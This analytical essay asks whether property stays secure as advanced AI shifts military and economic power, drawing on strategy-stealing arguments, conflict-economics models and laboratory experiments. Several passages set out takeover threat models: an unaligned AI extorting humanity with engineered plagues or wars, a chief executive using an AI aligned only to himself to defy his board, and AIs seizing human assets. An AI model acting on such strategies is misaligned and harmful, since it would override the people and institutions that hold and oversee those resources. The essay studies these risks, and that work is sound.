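# Whether property in land, energy and hardware stays secure when AI shifts the balance of force

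## The copying argument and what it assumes about land, energy and hardware

Security of property is the probability, over a stated period, that a holder keeps possession and control of an asset. That probability is high for a house or a power station in a peaceful country. The usual explanations are that holders can defend what they have, that nearly everyone gains from a rule against taking, that powerful parties have made agreements, and that a state enforces titles. All of these depend in part on the balance of force, meaning the relative ability of different parties to take, hold or destroy assets against resistance. Advanced AI could upset that balance by quickly making some owners much richer and better armed than their neighbours.

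Even if engineers solve the alignment problem, so that every AI does what its owner wants, owners will still want different things. Human-centred owners want resources mainly for human lives and values, including homes, farmland, schools and free time. Growth-maximising owners put nearly everything into gaining more resources and power. The optimistic "strategy-stealing argument" holds that human-centred owners need not lose ground, because they can copy whatever their rivals do to grow. The argument is a good one, but it assumes that human-centred owners still have the land, energy sources and hardware they started with.

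### The argument with a hostile AI, and without one

The standard version of the copying argument comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He was worried about an unaligned AI, one with goals that humans do not share. If such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, one might hope that humans would end up directing at least 99% of the universe's resources.

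1. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with 1% of resources, the same as the AI.
2. Each group acquires influence as effectively as the unaligned AI does.
3. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI.
4. The 99 groups together should therefore expect 99% of the total.

The whole argument depends on step 2, the strategy-stealing assumption. This is the assumption that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run.

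The term "stealing" comes from the theory of board games and doesn't refer to theft. In a game where both players have the same moves and an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed win. Otherwise, the first player could make any move and then follow the second player's winning strategy, and both would win, which is impossible. The proof concerns which strategies are available and doesn't involve anyone actually copying an opponent. It also applies only to the player who moves first, so it gives no assurance to a property holder who waits to see what a rival does and then imitates it.

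*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates the argument with a hedge fund that has $1 million and mistakenly gives $100,000 of it to a competitor. If the competitor's money grows faster, the competitor will eventually hold nearly all of their combined wealth, however little it started with. The fund can prevent this by splitting its remaining $900,000 into nine funds of $100,000 that each invest as the competitor does. It should then keep about 90% of the combined wealth. The plan fails if the fund cannot find out what the competitor is doing or lacks the engineers to copy it.

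Much of the trouble disappears if the unaligned AI is replaced by growth-maximising owners whose AIs are as obedient as everybody else's. Christiano considers failed alignment the most important way for the assumption to break down, and in this case alignment has succeeded. The hedge fund's two difficulties also shrink, provided that human-centred owners can get AI of the same quality. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, looks at much the same case. He sets aside every extra burden of pointing an AI at good values and asks whether the content of the values could still be a handicap. He thinks it could, and his starkest example involves values that seek only growth.

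Christiano finds copying most plausible for gathering resources, where an aligned AI can do exactly what its rival does, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". But a bank account is a bank's promise that courts enforce, so this claim assumes that banks and courts treat both depositors alike. The open question is whether they would still do so once one depositor is far stronger than the other.

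### What the theorems guarantee

Christiano took the symmetry step from Jessica Taylor, who proved two theorems about unit-sum games. In such a game, each of *n* players chooses an action, perhaps without knowing some fact about the environment, and receives a share of the payoff. The shares are never negative and always add up to one. The game is symmetric if relabelling the players only relabels their shares, so no player starts with an advantage. Players may form coalitions, and each player belongs to exactly one.

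Taylor's first theorem says that for any number of players and any small quantity ε, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition with more than half the players can secure an expected share of at least 1 − ε, leaving everyone else at most ε. In her example, everyone names a whole number from 1 to *k*, and those who named the most popular number split the total equally. A majority coalition draws a number at random, in private, and all its members name it, so that number is certain to be the most popular. An outsider names the same number with probability 1/*k*, so with *k* = 100 all the outsiders together can expect at most 1% of the total. This is true even if the outsiders are 49 owners out of 100, know the majority's method and copy it by agreeing on a random number of their own.

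The optimistic argument rests on the second theorem. Suppose a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for a whole number *k* greater than 1, and knows the strategies that everyone else will follow. Then it has a strategy that gives it an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. The proof works as in the example with 99 groups. The coalition forms *k* − 1 groups of the same size as the opposition, and each group plays the opposition's strategy, randomizing independently. By symmetry, each group has the same expected share as the opposition. With 99% of the players, *k* is 100 and the guarantee is 99%. With 60%, *k* can only be 2, and the guarantee drops to one half. A coalition with less than half the players gets no guarantee.

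No better proof could guarantee the 60% a full 60% of the total, as a five-player game shows. Each player picks red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, which the smaller group divides. Two players who agree to pick different colours always come out ahead of the other three, even if the three see their choices first. If the payoffs are rescaled to sum to one, those three, who are 60% of the players, get at most half of the total.

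For property, the conditions matter more than the conclusions. The total is fixed, so nobody can gain by threatening to destroy part of it. The game is symmetric, so nobody starts with an advantage. No move removes a player or takes what he already holds, so every player is still in the game when the payout comes. The guarantee applies to a coalition as a whole. An owner with one modest farm is always a minority on his own, and he keeps a share only if the rest of his coalition lets him.

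Taylor herself pointed out a gap in the copying argument. How a party should gain resources depends on its circumstances, so a strategy in her games has to represent something like a way of turning one's own circumstances into gains. It is not obvious how to infer such a strategy from another party's behaviour in order to copy it.

### Copying a method, occupying a site

An asset is rival if one party's use of it denies it to others. Land, power plants and chips are rival, while knowledge is non-rival. Any number of firms can use a chip design at once, but only one can run its program on a given part of a chip at a given moment.

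The strategy-stealing argument is most convincing for non-rival things. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay on whether a leading country could come to dominate the world economy without aggression, gives good reasons to expect technology to spread. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting what others had already discovered. Just by announcing its reasoning model o1, with a graph of performance against computing power, OpenAI made it much easier for others to build similar systems. A country can hardly stop foreigners from obtaining a robot or chip and taking it apart.

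Copying a method does not give the copier a site to use it on. If a growth-maximising owner has taken the only stretch of coast with deep water and a grid connection, a neighbour can learn exactly how he developed it but has no such coast to develop. The problem is less severe for hardware, because a factory can make more chips, but the factory still needs land and power.

A Forethought essay raises the same difficulty about the solar system's resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and a country with a temporary lead might seize much of the rest. The essay leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system's resources, which would require some lasting advantage from getting there first. Even if countries took resources only in proportion to their output, a temporary lead could become permanent, because the leader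 would already hold its share of the sunlight by the time others caught up on technology.

Timing also matters for assets that already have owners. One critic of the strategy-stealing assumption imagines two gunfighters with equal reflexes. The winning strategy is to shoot first, so a man who waits to copy his opponent acts too late. Defenders answer, correctly, that the assumption is only that an equally good strategy exists, not that it is wise to imitate an opponent after he has acted. Either man could have decided beforehand to shoot first. But this defence does not show that property is secure. If a neighbour plans to seize your farm, the equivalent strategy is to seize his before he moves. A human-centred owner who did this might keep a constant share of the world's farmland, in expectation, without keeping his own farm secure.

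### Christiano's doubts and his critics'

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. No entry is plain seizure of assets, but several bear on it.

One asymmetry is fragility. People need food, air and a working ecosystem, but an AI that cares only about paperclips does not, so it could gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague. The asymmetry is smaller between two human owners, since a plague endangers both. But an owner whose wealth is in sealed data centres still has less to fear from a poisoned river than one whose wealth is in orchards.

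Threats also distort bargaining. If 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, the 1% may threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the majority cannot copy this strategy. Christiano is unsure how serious this problem is, but could imagine it being a big deal. The researcher Wei Dai has since built a small game in which the player who minds mutual ruin more does best to surrender on the first move. Recklessness can also give an owner an advantage. One who cares little whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous methods that a careful owner must avoid. Christiano is less worried about this, because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident.

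Coordination is another problem, because a small party with simple, explicit goals may act as one, while the 99 human groups are hypothetical. Christiano expects tolerable solutions to this. The last problem he lists is that people also want things other than influence over the far future. If humans with 99% of resources devote only a tenth of them to that influence, while an AI with 1% devotes everything, he would not be surprised if the AI ended up with 10% of the influence. Such a rival might also expand more ruthlessly. Carlsmith explicitly describes one side as willing to lie, cheat and steal and the other as unwilling. Refusing to steal is a small disadvantage while the police catch thieves, but a large one where theft works.

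Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing is not really true, but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying the ways it might fail. He adds, more importantly here, that a large coalition of humans need not copy a minority, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. Burglary is rare for roughly this reason. But the same holds for whoever has the greater force, so if growth-maximising owners come to hold most of the wealth and arms, they will be able to stop human-centred owners.

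Several readers thought the list showed that its author was wrong. One found it persuasive evidence that the assumption is mostly false, since the unaligned side does better than its resources would predict even under close to ideal conditions. Another would have concluded that the assumption is more or less totally false and a waste of time, because a hostile AI can start wars, pandemics and famines while humans bicker and keep to their laws and taboos. A third argued that current technology favours attack so heavily that a hostile group with 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of victory, though he gave no calculation for the figure. A more theoretical objection is that Taylor's theorems cover one contrived game and one kind of large, well-informed coalition, and that the real world is not unit-sum, because war destroys some of what the sides are fighting over.

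Defenders reply that if engineers solve alignment, the long-run contest over resources is close to unit-sum, with a few exceptions. They also find the assumption useful as a baseline, since pessimists must then name the specific asymmetry that worries them. That seems the right way to use it. If every AI obeys, objections about machines that humans cannot understand or control lose most of their weight, but objections about first strikes, threats and disunity remain as strong, because they concern force and an obedient AI can use force on its owner's behalf.

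### Three ways to lose

Discussions of AI and wealth often run together three quite different losses.

The simplest way to lose property is for somebody else to occupy the land or carry off the chips. *On owning galaxies* uses the example of the Aztecs, who were very rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, and lost their gold to them. The essay concludes that people who own a great deal will probably lose it if they are next to someone much more powerful. The conquest shows that a title means little to an invader who does not recognise the law behind it, though a single case cannot establish how likely such a loss is.

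Owners can lose control of property while keeping legal title to it. *On owning galaxies* imagines a chief executive who has somehow aligned an AI to himself, and a board that reminds him of its legal right to remove him. The author clearly expects him not to step down. The shareholders would still own the company, and could presumably still sell their shares to buyers who didn't know what had happened.

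An owner can also keep every acre and still lose relative wealth, by becoming a smaller part of the economy. Forethought shows how this could happen without any aggression. Two economies growing at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size. But if growth speeds up as output rises, along the curve *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is starting output and *k* is a constant, the larger economy increases its share of total output even though both follow the same rule. Suppose two isolated economies start at 60 and 40. By the time the larger has doubled to 120, the smaller has reached only 60, and its share has dropped from 40% to 33%. When the larger reaches 600, the smaller is at 100 and has 14% of the total.

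Through trade, a group can count as large even if none of its members is. Of 100 people with equal shares of output, any 51 could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49. As in the number-naming game, everyone starts equal and uses the same methods, but a minority ends up with almost nothing. Forethought cautions that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly, and that the 51 would also have to stop their technology from leaking, which might take a very large effort.

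Copying remedies this third loss, at least when returns do not depend on size, but it will not bring back a lost site or restore control of a company.

An owner can lose most of her share of wealth without losing any of her share of land. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes and, separately, half each of a fixed stock of land. The human-centred owner's fortune grows at 5% a year and the growth-maximising owner's at 30%. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses 30% as the threshold above which growth of the whole world economy counts as explosive. After 20 years the slower fortune has multiplied by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, and the faster by 1.30²⁰, or about 190. The human-centred owner then has 2.65/(2.65 + 190), or about 1.4%, of their combined fortunes, but she still has half the land if nobody has sold or seized any.

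Given these figures, Christiano also seems too relaxed in expecting that people who care less about the long term would suffer only a one-time loss of influence. He is right if they set aside a fixed share of their wealth and invest the rest as their rivals do. But if their way of life lowers the growth rate every year, the loss compounds. He notes that a majority could recover some of the advantage by taxing savers, but this works only if the majority can still pass and collect the tax.

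The second calculation concerns expropriation, meaning the taking of an asset from its holder without consent, by force or by law, with or without compensation. If the risk is a constant 1% a year, the chance of still holding the asset after a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance falls to 50% after 69 years. Over a century, an owner with many scattered plots and independent risks could expect to keep about 37% of them, while an owner whose plots all depend on one government or one army faces a 63% chance of losing them all. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the chance of still holding an asset after a century is 90%. Over a thousand years, a risk of 1% a year leaves a chance of about one in 23,000, so holding land for the very long term requires a yearly risk far below what would seem safe over an ordinary lifetime.

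It is optimistic to assume the risk stays constant. After 20 years in the first example, one owner is about 72 times as rich as the other, and they are still neighbours. If the yearly risk were 1% for those 20 years and 3% for the next 80, the slower owner's chance of keeping her land for the century would be about 7%, compared with 37% at a constant 1%. Whether a richer neighbour raises the risk depends on how much he must spend to take the land and how much she must spend to keep it.

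## Holding an asset by being able to defend it

An owner who cannot call on a court or the police has to protect her land herself or pay somebody to do it. Economists analyse disputes over such assets with contest models, in which each side's chance of winning depends on how much both spend on fighting. Trygve Haavelmo built the first in 1954. According to *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006), it had no discernible influence, and most of the work came after 1990, led by Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman. The models also cover lawsuits and lobbying, which *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) counts as conflict because each side spends money to cancel out the other's spending.

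### A worked contest over one asset

Suppose a power station is worth *V* to both its holder and an attacker. The holder spends *h* on defence, the attacker spends *a* on attack, and each dollar of attack is θ times as effective as a dollar of defence. The holder's chance of keeping the station is *h*/(*h* + θ*a*), and neither side gets back what it spent.

The number θ is a simple measure of the offence-defence balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to take or destroy an asset with what its holder must spend to protect it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think the defender typically has the advantage, which would put θ below 1. Mountains and walls lower θ, and better weapons for the attacker raise it. AI could raise or lower it.

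If both sides arm at the same time, each has to choose the best level of spending given what the other will spend.

1. The holder expects *Vh*/(*h* + θ*a*) − *h*. One more dollar of defence raises the first term by θ*aV*/(*h* + θ*a*)², so she goes on spending until this equals 1.
2. One more dollar of attack raises the attacker's expected winnings by θ*hV*/(*h* + θ*a*)², and he too goes on spending until this equals 1.
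3. Both conditions can hold only if *a* = *h*. Putting *a* = *h* into either of them shows that each side spends θ*V*/(1 + θ)².
4. The holder keeps the station with probability 1/(1 + θ). After subtracting her spending, she can expect *V*/(1 + θ)².

With equal weapons, θ = 1, each side spends *V*/4 and has an even chance of winning. The station is then worth *V*/4 to its holder, and together they use up half its value fighting over it. At θ = 9, she has a 10% chance of keeping the station, and it is worth *V*/100 to her. Together they spend only 18% of *V*, because she has little reason to resist and he has little need to try harder. So a lack of fighting is poor evidence that property is secure.

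A holder can often build her defences first, where the attacker can see them. The first dollar he spends on attack then brings him θ*V*/*h*, which is less than a dollar if *h* is more than θ*V*. She can therefore deter him by spending θ*V*, which leaves her with (1 − θ)*V*. This is her best policy if θ is at most 1/2. If θ is higher, she does better by spending *V*/(4θ) and accepting some risk of losing. At θ = 0.75, for example, deterrence would leave her with *V*/4, while the cheaper defence leaves her with *V*/3 on average. If θ is more than 1, deterrence costs more than the station is worth.

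| θ | Chance of keeping, both arm at once | Value to holder | Chance of keeping, holder arms first | Value to holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.83*V* | 100% | 0.90*V* |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.44*V* | 100% | 0.50*V* |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25*V* | 50% | 0.25*V* |
| 3 | 25% | 0.06*V* | 17% | 0.08*V* |
| 9 | 10% | 0.01*V* | 6% | 0.03*V* |

Deterrence matters a great deal to someone who wants to hold land for centuries. If a rival challenges her every year and both arm at once, she can keep the yearly risk down to 1% only if θ is about 1/99. If she can arm first, θ = 1/2 is enough to eliminate the risk, but this costs her half the land's value.

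These formulas do not include the attacker's wealth. A man 72 times as rich as his neighbour still has no reason to spend more than *V*/4 on taking an asset worth *V*, if both arm at the same time. His wealth matters if she cannot pay for her side of the contest. If their weapons are equal but she can raise only 1% of *V*, his best response is to spend 9% of *V*. She then has a 10% chance of keeping the asset, the same as if she could pay but his weapons were nine times as good. She could try to borrow against the asset, but a lender would consider the risk that she would lose it.

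A rich owner can also buy better weapons, which raises θ, or he may want the asset more. If it is worth *r* times as much to him as to her, he spends *r* times as much, and her chance of keeping it falls to 1/(1 + *r*θ). A growth-maximising owner who could put a data centre on her orchard may well value the land at ten times what she does. He could also afford to buy it, and would probably prefer buying it where fighting is expensive.

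### How decisive fighting is

So far, twice the effective force has meant two-to-one odds of winning. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) considers a more general rule, in which the odds are the ratio of the two sides' efforts raised to a power *m*, the decisiveness of the conflict. A side with twice the force wins 59% of the time if *m* = 0.5, 67% if *m* = 1, and 89% if *m* = 3. As *m* grows without limit, the rule approaches the Lanchester equations, a classic description of military combat in which the larger force always wins.

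Under this rule, an undefended asset falls to anyone who spends anything on taking it. Both sides would gain if both disarmed, but each would then be tempted to rearm, so peace without weapons cannot last. Hirshleifer thought this a serious flaw, since countries do sometimes live in peace and sometimes surrender. He proposed an alternative in which the odds depend on the difference between the two efforts. In one of his examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66 on fighting and gets 93% of the prize. The second surrenders without spending anything and still keeps 7%, because a conqueror has trouble finding and carrying off everything. If the prize is worth 100 to both, neither side arms and each gets half.

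He expected the ratio rule to fit an open battlefield with full information and weapons that don't lose effectiveness, and the difference rule to fit places with refuges, poor information and weary victors. A solar farm under constant drone surveillance looks more like the open battlefield, which is bad for a weak holder because an open battlefield lacks the refuges that let her keep something.

*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) finds that anarchy can last only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive. It defines anarchy as a system in which people seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Such a system can be orderly. Hirshleifer's examples include animal territories and the relations between countries, which both show regular patterns.

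A simplified version shows why. Two owners hold 60% and 40% of a territory and spend the same fraction of their income on weapons. Every year they fight over the whole territory and divide it according to each side's chance of winning. If decisiveness, *m*, is 0.5, the larger share falls to 55% after one year and 52.5% after two, and the owners' shares eventually even out. If *m* = 1, the split stays at 60:40. If *m* = 2, the larger share rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and then 99.8% over four years. When decisiveness is above 1, the larger owner's lead keeps growing because the territory gained each year funds more weapons for the next. Hirshleifer's later *The macrotechnology of conflict* likewise concludes that success makes further success easier, and that one dominant winner is likely in the long run unless decisiveness is low.

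This result assumes that each side acts as a single fighter. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) replaces the two fighters with groups whose members would each rather leave the fighting to others. In this model, anarchy can last even when decisiveness is above 1, because free-riding holds back the stronger side too. This is somewhat reassuring for a world of human armies, but less so for one in which every AI obeys its owner, because an owner with a thousand obedient machines has no free-riders and is closer to the single fighter in Hirshleifer's model.

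### Why the poorer side often gains

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that poorer or smaller sides in such contests often improve their position relative to richer or larger ones. A poor side has little to produce with, so it gives up little by fighting, and it stands to gain a share of a much larger fortune. It therefore puts a larger part of its resources into weapons than the rich side does.

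Garfinkel and Skaperdas analyze a version in which each side divides its resources between weapons and production, and the two then fight over everything they have produced. If both are equally productive, each puts *m*/(*m* + 1) times the average of the two sides' resources into weapons. If they start with 60 and 40, and *m* = 1, each puts 25 into weapons, which is 42% of the richer side's resources and 63% of the poorer side's. Together they produce 50, and each can expect to end up with 25. Under secure property, they would have had 60 and 40.

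This complete equality, which Hirshleifer calls the strong form of the paradox, occurs only if the gap in resources is small enough. When *m* = 1, the richer side must have less than three times as much as the poorer. Beyond that, the poorer side puts everything into weapons and still gets less than half of the output. If it starts with a fraction *s* of all resources, where *s* is below a quarter, it ends up with a fraction √*s* of the output. In the example with growth rates of 5% and 30%, the human-centred owner's share of the combined fortunes fell to 1.4% after 20 years. With that share, she would get about 12% of the output in this model.

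She can hold her land only by producing nothing, spending everything she has on weapons, and living on what she can take from her neighbour. The argument that human-centred owners can copy their rivals is true here in a sense, but copying them leaves no farms or schools on her land.

The result also depends on decisiveness, *m*. If the two sides start with 90 and 10, the poorer side ends up with about 32% of the output when *m* = 1, but only about 7% when *m* = 4, which is less than the 10% it started with. A rich owner therefore has good reason to prefer weapons that turn a small advantage into certain victory.

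In the same model, the more productive side fights less, because it gives up more output for each weapon it makes. If it is four times as productive and *m* = 1, it has only a one-third chance of winning. So an AI that quadrupled a neighbour's output per acre, without improving his weapons, might make him less dangerous. But these results can fail for some production processes, including ones in which the two sides' contributions complement each other.

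Applying the paradox to land raises a more basic problem. Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume that each side's basic resource, a mixture of labour and land, is secure, and that the two sides fight only over what it yields. The poorer side survives to fight again because nobody can take its land, but an attacker who can take the land as well may need to win only once.

### Laboratory tests

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the paradox in 24 experiments with 279 people. They paired the participants and gave each person an endowment to divide between productive and appropriative effort. Productive effort determined the pair's total income, and appropriative effort determined each person's share. Some people kept the same partner throughout, while others got a new one every round.

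The participants' behaviour was much closer to what theory predicts for self-interested players than to what would have maximised their joint income. They cooperated somewhat more when they had fixed partners, and somewhat more in the sixteenth round than overall. According to the summary in Duffy and Kim's *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (2003), people produced less when the rules favoured taking, and under some of the rules the gap in incomes became smaller than the gap in endowments. This is decent support for the paradox. But nobody could permanently lose their endowment, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the land itself is at stake.

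Another experiment, by Carter and Anderton in 2001, is closer to the power station example. A defender first chose how much to spend on protection, and an attacker who could see this choice then decided how much to spend on predation. When the experimenters changed how effective attack was relative to defence, the amount of predation changed, as the theory predicts.

Duffy and Kim had groups of ten people choose, in each of 30 rounds, whether to be a producer or a predator. Producers also decided how much of their time to spend on defence. Predation was 3.4 times as effective as defence. At that ratio, the theory predicts that 77% of the group will be predators and that producers will spend 77% of their time guarding what they make. Output would then be about 5% of what a group free of predation could produce. The results roughly matched these predictions, though producers often defended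 themselves too little, which attracted still more predators. One session had a few rounds in which nobody produced anything.

In other sessions an eleventh participant, paid the same as a producer, set one level of defence for all the producers. In theory the best choice is slightly more than 77%. Predation is then unprofitable, everyone produces, and output is more than four times as high. The groups reached this outcome quickly and consistently. The weapons were the same as before, and people gained only because no producer could create a weak point by spending less on defence.

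People also fight more often than the simplest theory suggests. In *An Experimental Analysis of Asymmetric Power in Conflict Bargaining*, participants could agree on how to divide a prize or fight for it, with the stronger side more likely to win. Stronger participants asked for a larger share, but not as large as their strength would justify, and a significant proportion of pairs fought whether their strengths were close or far apart. A large imbalance of force may therefore not even bring the peace one would expect from the worked example.

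### Taking by rank and taking by wealth

In the contest models, fighting uses up resources and its outcome is uncertain. A second family of models assumes that the stronger party can always take what it wants without using up any resources.

Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, rank everyone by strength. Suppose three owners each want one site. The strongest takes the site he likes best, the second takes her favourite of the other two, and the weakest gets what is left. Nobody has any reason to move, since each prefers what they have to anything held by someone weaker. No exchange can make one of them better off without making another worse off, so the outcome is efficient in the economist's sense. The paper is partly a satire of economists who praise markets for these properties. Strength can mean seniority or the ability to charm or persuade, as well as the capacity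 for violence, as Richter and Rubinstein (2024) note in their own *Equilibrium in the Jungle*.

The weakest owner has a site only because the other two want no more than one each. Limited wants are a reasonable assumption for people who want a house, and for human-centred owners more generally. But if the strongest owner wanted to maximise growth, it would take all three sites.

Strength in the jungle model is fixed from the start, but wealth can buy an army. James Jordan's *Pillage and Property* (2006) examines the case in which wealth itself is power. In its model, any group can rob a group with less total wealth at no cost, and nobody else intervenes. A distribution is stable if one person has everything or two people have half each. Equal thirds are unstable because any two owners can rob the third and end up with half each.

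Jordan also identifies a larger set of distributions that can survive if people look ahead. In these, everyone has either nothing or a share reached by repeatedly halving the total, such as 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8. Suppose one owner has half and two others have a quarter each. The largest owner could rob one of the smaller owners if the other stood aside, but he would then have three quarters and could rob the other too. If the other expects this, she will help defend the first, and together they are just strong enough to match him.

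A small change can upset the balance. Four owners with a quarter each are safe, but if one grows to 26% and another shrinks to 24%, the larger can take everything the smaller has. That leaves shares of 50%, 25%, 25% and nothing, which is again stable. Different growth rates alone would be enough to open such a gap. In practice, robbery uses up resources and can fail, so a gap of two percentage points would be unlikely to ruin the smaller owner, but Jordan's model shows what happens as conflict becomes more decisive.

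*Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990) also treats resources as the means of defeating opponents, but under different assumptions it describes at least one abstract world in which every country keeps its sovereignty with nobody to enforce agreements.

### Equal force in the California gold fields

The best-known historical case is the California gold rush. When James Marshall found gold in 1848, California was passing from Mexico to the United States, and no working law gave private miners a right to the ground. Many of the soldiers who might have kept order deserted to dig, and thousands of armed men arrived to compete for the same river beds.

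The economist John Umbeck studied the rules these miners made for themselves, in work that includes *Might Makes Rights* (1981). He theorized that nobody would accept an agreement that gave him less than he could get by fighting. A revolver makes a small man about as dangerous as a large one, so the miners were roughly equal in force, and their agreements should have given them roughly equal claims. They generally did, since miners in a district typically met, agreed on a maximum claim size, and allowed each man one claim on the same terms. There was surprisingly little violence over claims, even with so many guns around.

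This fits the theory well, but other explanations fit too. Equal plots are also easy to agree on and measure, and many miners probably thought them fair. Umbeck could observe the claims much better than the balance of force. The case also offers limited comfort, because the rules protected armed miners from one another but did not protect the Native Californians already living on the land. Miners and militias killed thousands of them and drove many others out.

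### Fights that can destroy the asset

In all these models someone ends up with the asset, but a war over a power station can easily destroy it. Wei Dai's button game shows how the risk of destruction favours whoever minds it less.

Two players, A and B, are in a contest that at most one of them can win. Each values their own victory at 3 and mutual ruin at 0. A values a victory for B at 2, but B values a victory for A at 0, so B is indifferent between defeat and ruin. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A the victory with 60% probability and otherwise ruins both players. If A passes, B has the same three options, and B's button gives B the victory with 60% probability. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

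To solve the game, start at the end.

1. If B's turn comes, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing. B will press.
2. If A passes, A can therefore expect only a 60% chance of B's victory, worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.
3. If A presses, A can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
4. If A surrenders, A gets 2 for certain. So A surrenders, and B wins without touching the button.

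A would press if A valued B's victory at less than 1.8. The party that can tolerate defeat gives way. Changing who plays which part shows that the difference between the two players matters more than how careful they are on average. In this table, a "careful" player has A's values and a "reckless" player has B's.

| First to move | Second to move | What happens | Chance of ruin | Value to first | Value to second |
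|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Reckless | The first surrenders | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| Reckless | Careful | The first presses | 40% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Careful | Careful | Both pass | 0% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Reckless | Reckless | The first presses | 40% | 1.8 | 0 |

Two careful players live in peace. A careful player who faces a reckless one does badly whoever goes first. She cannot fix this by copying his behaviour, because she prefers defeat to ruin and he knows it, so he would not believe her if she threatened to press.

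Human-centred owners will often be careful. A family, for example, would rather see a stranger farm its valley than see the valley poisoned. A growth-maximising owner may be careful too, since a ruined valley is no use for growth. He becomes reckless only if a rival's success is worth no more to him than a ruined valley, which may well be true of an owner who cares only about how much he himself controls.

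Being able to destroy an asset can also protect a weak holder. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues ran a laboratory contest in which defeated players could destroy resources instead of handing them over. When players did not meet repeatedly, this option could reduce the effort they put into taking and leave the group better off overall, because conquest is less attractive when the loser can destroy the spoils. The same reasoning applies to a holder who can credibly threaten to wreck her chips before an attacker seizes them. The threat works better for chips and machinery than for land, which is hard to destroy and which the holder would want to live on.

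### What the models leave out

If everyone's output were open to seizure by equals, and *m* were 1, half of all resources would go into weapons. Skaperdas and Vaidya report that military spending was about 2.3% of world output in 2023. Military budgets leave out police, locks and lawyers, and war itself costs much more. They cite an estimate that the welfare cost of conflict averaged 8% of consumption across many countries over thirty years. Even so, the world spends far less on fighting than the simplest models imply. Most property is evidently not open to seizure from day to day, and each holder's ability to defend it cannot be the whole reason.

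The models fit the evidence better when assets are exposed. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite a finding that conflict between two countries is three times as likely when only one has oil and it lies very near the border as when neither has oil. This is what one would expect when a valuable asset is easy to reach and cannot be moved.

Nobody can yet say with confidence what θ or *m* is for a given asset. As of 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of how weapons turn into victories. The conclusions are very sensitive to both θ and *m*. For example, a poor owner may gain on a rich one if decisiveness is below 1, but may lose everything if it is slightly above 1.

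The standard models are also static. *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Cooperation* (Eggert, Itaya and Mino, 2008) points out that the people in them care only about the present. When people in its own model look ahead and fight over a stock that builds up over time, many outcomes become possible. They may settle into partial cooperation, in which they produce more and grab less, and two economies that start almost identical may end up with different levels of security. Looking ahead can also make conflict worse, because winning now may make people stronger later.

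Finally, the worked example leaves out the possibility of a deal. Fighting at θ = 9 uses up 18% of the asset's value, and both sides would gain if they divided that amount instead. But the attacker expects 81% from fighting, so he will accept no less, which leaves the holder at most 19%. Even with equal weapons, he would demand a quarter. If an owner keeps all her land beside a neighbour who could profitably attack it, the neighbour must stand to lose something beyond the cost of the fight.

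## Why a stronger party may still respect property

A neighbour who could seize a farm by force may still leave it alone, because taking it would weaken a rule that protects his own property. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), calls secure property a focal point, meaning a rule that people follow because each expects the others to. Driving on the right is an example. A driver has good reason to keep right even if he dislikes the other drivers and has the heaviest truck on the road.

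Assadi was writing about AIs that have their own goals and might take everything from humans. He proposes letting them earn wages and own things so that they would have something to lose. His explanation of why the strong hold back is more general, and he thinks it applies even if the weaker group produces nothing, does not trade with the stronger one and could not defend itself.

### Alaska and War Communism

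The other 49 states could seize Alaska's wealth, which is roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could win a war against Alaska, and they have more than enough votes to amend the constitution and strip Alaskans of their rights. Assadi thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because every other owner would fear being next. People would then invest less, leaving less to buy with the seized wealth. Divided equally, that wealth would give each of the other Americans about $3,000, which is less than a 4% fall in output would cost them in a single year.

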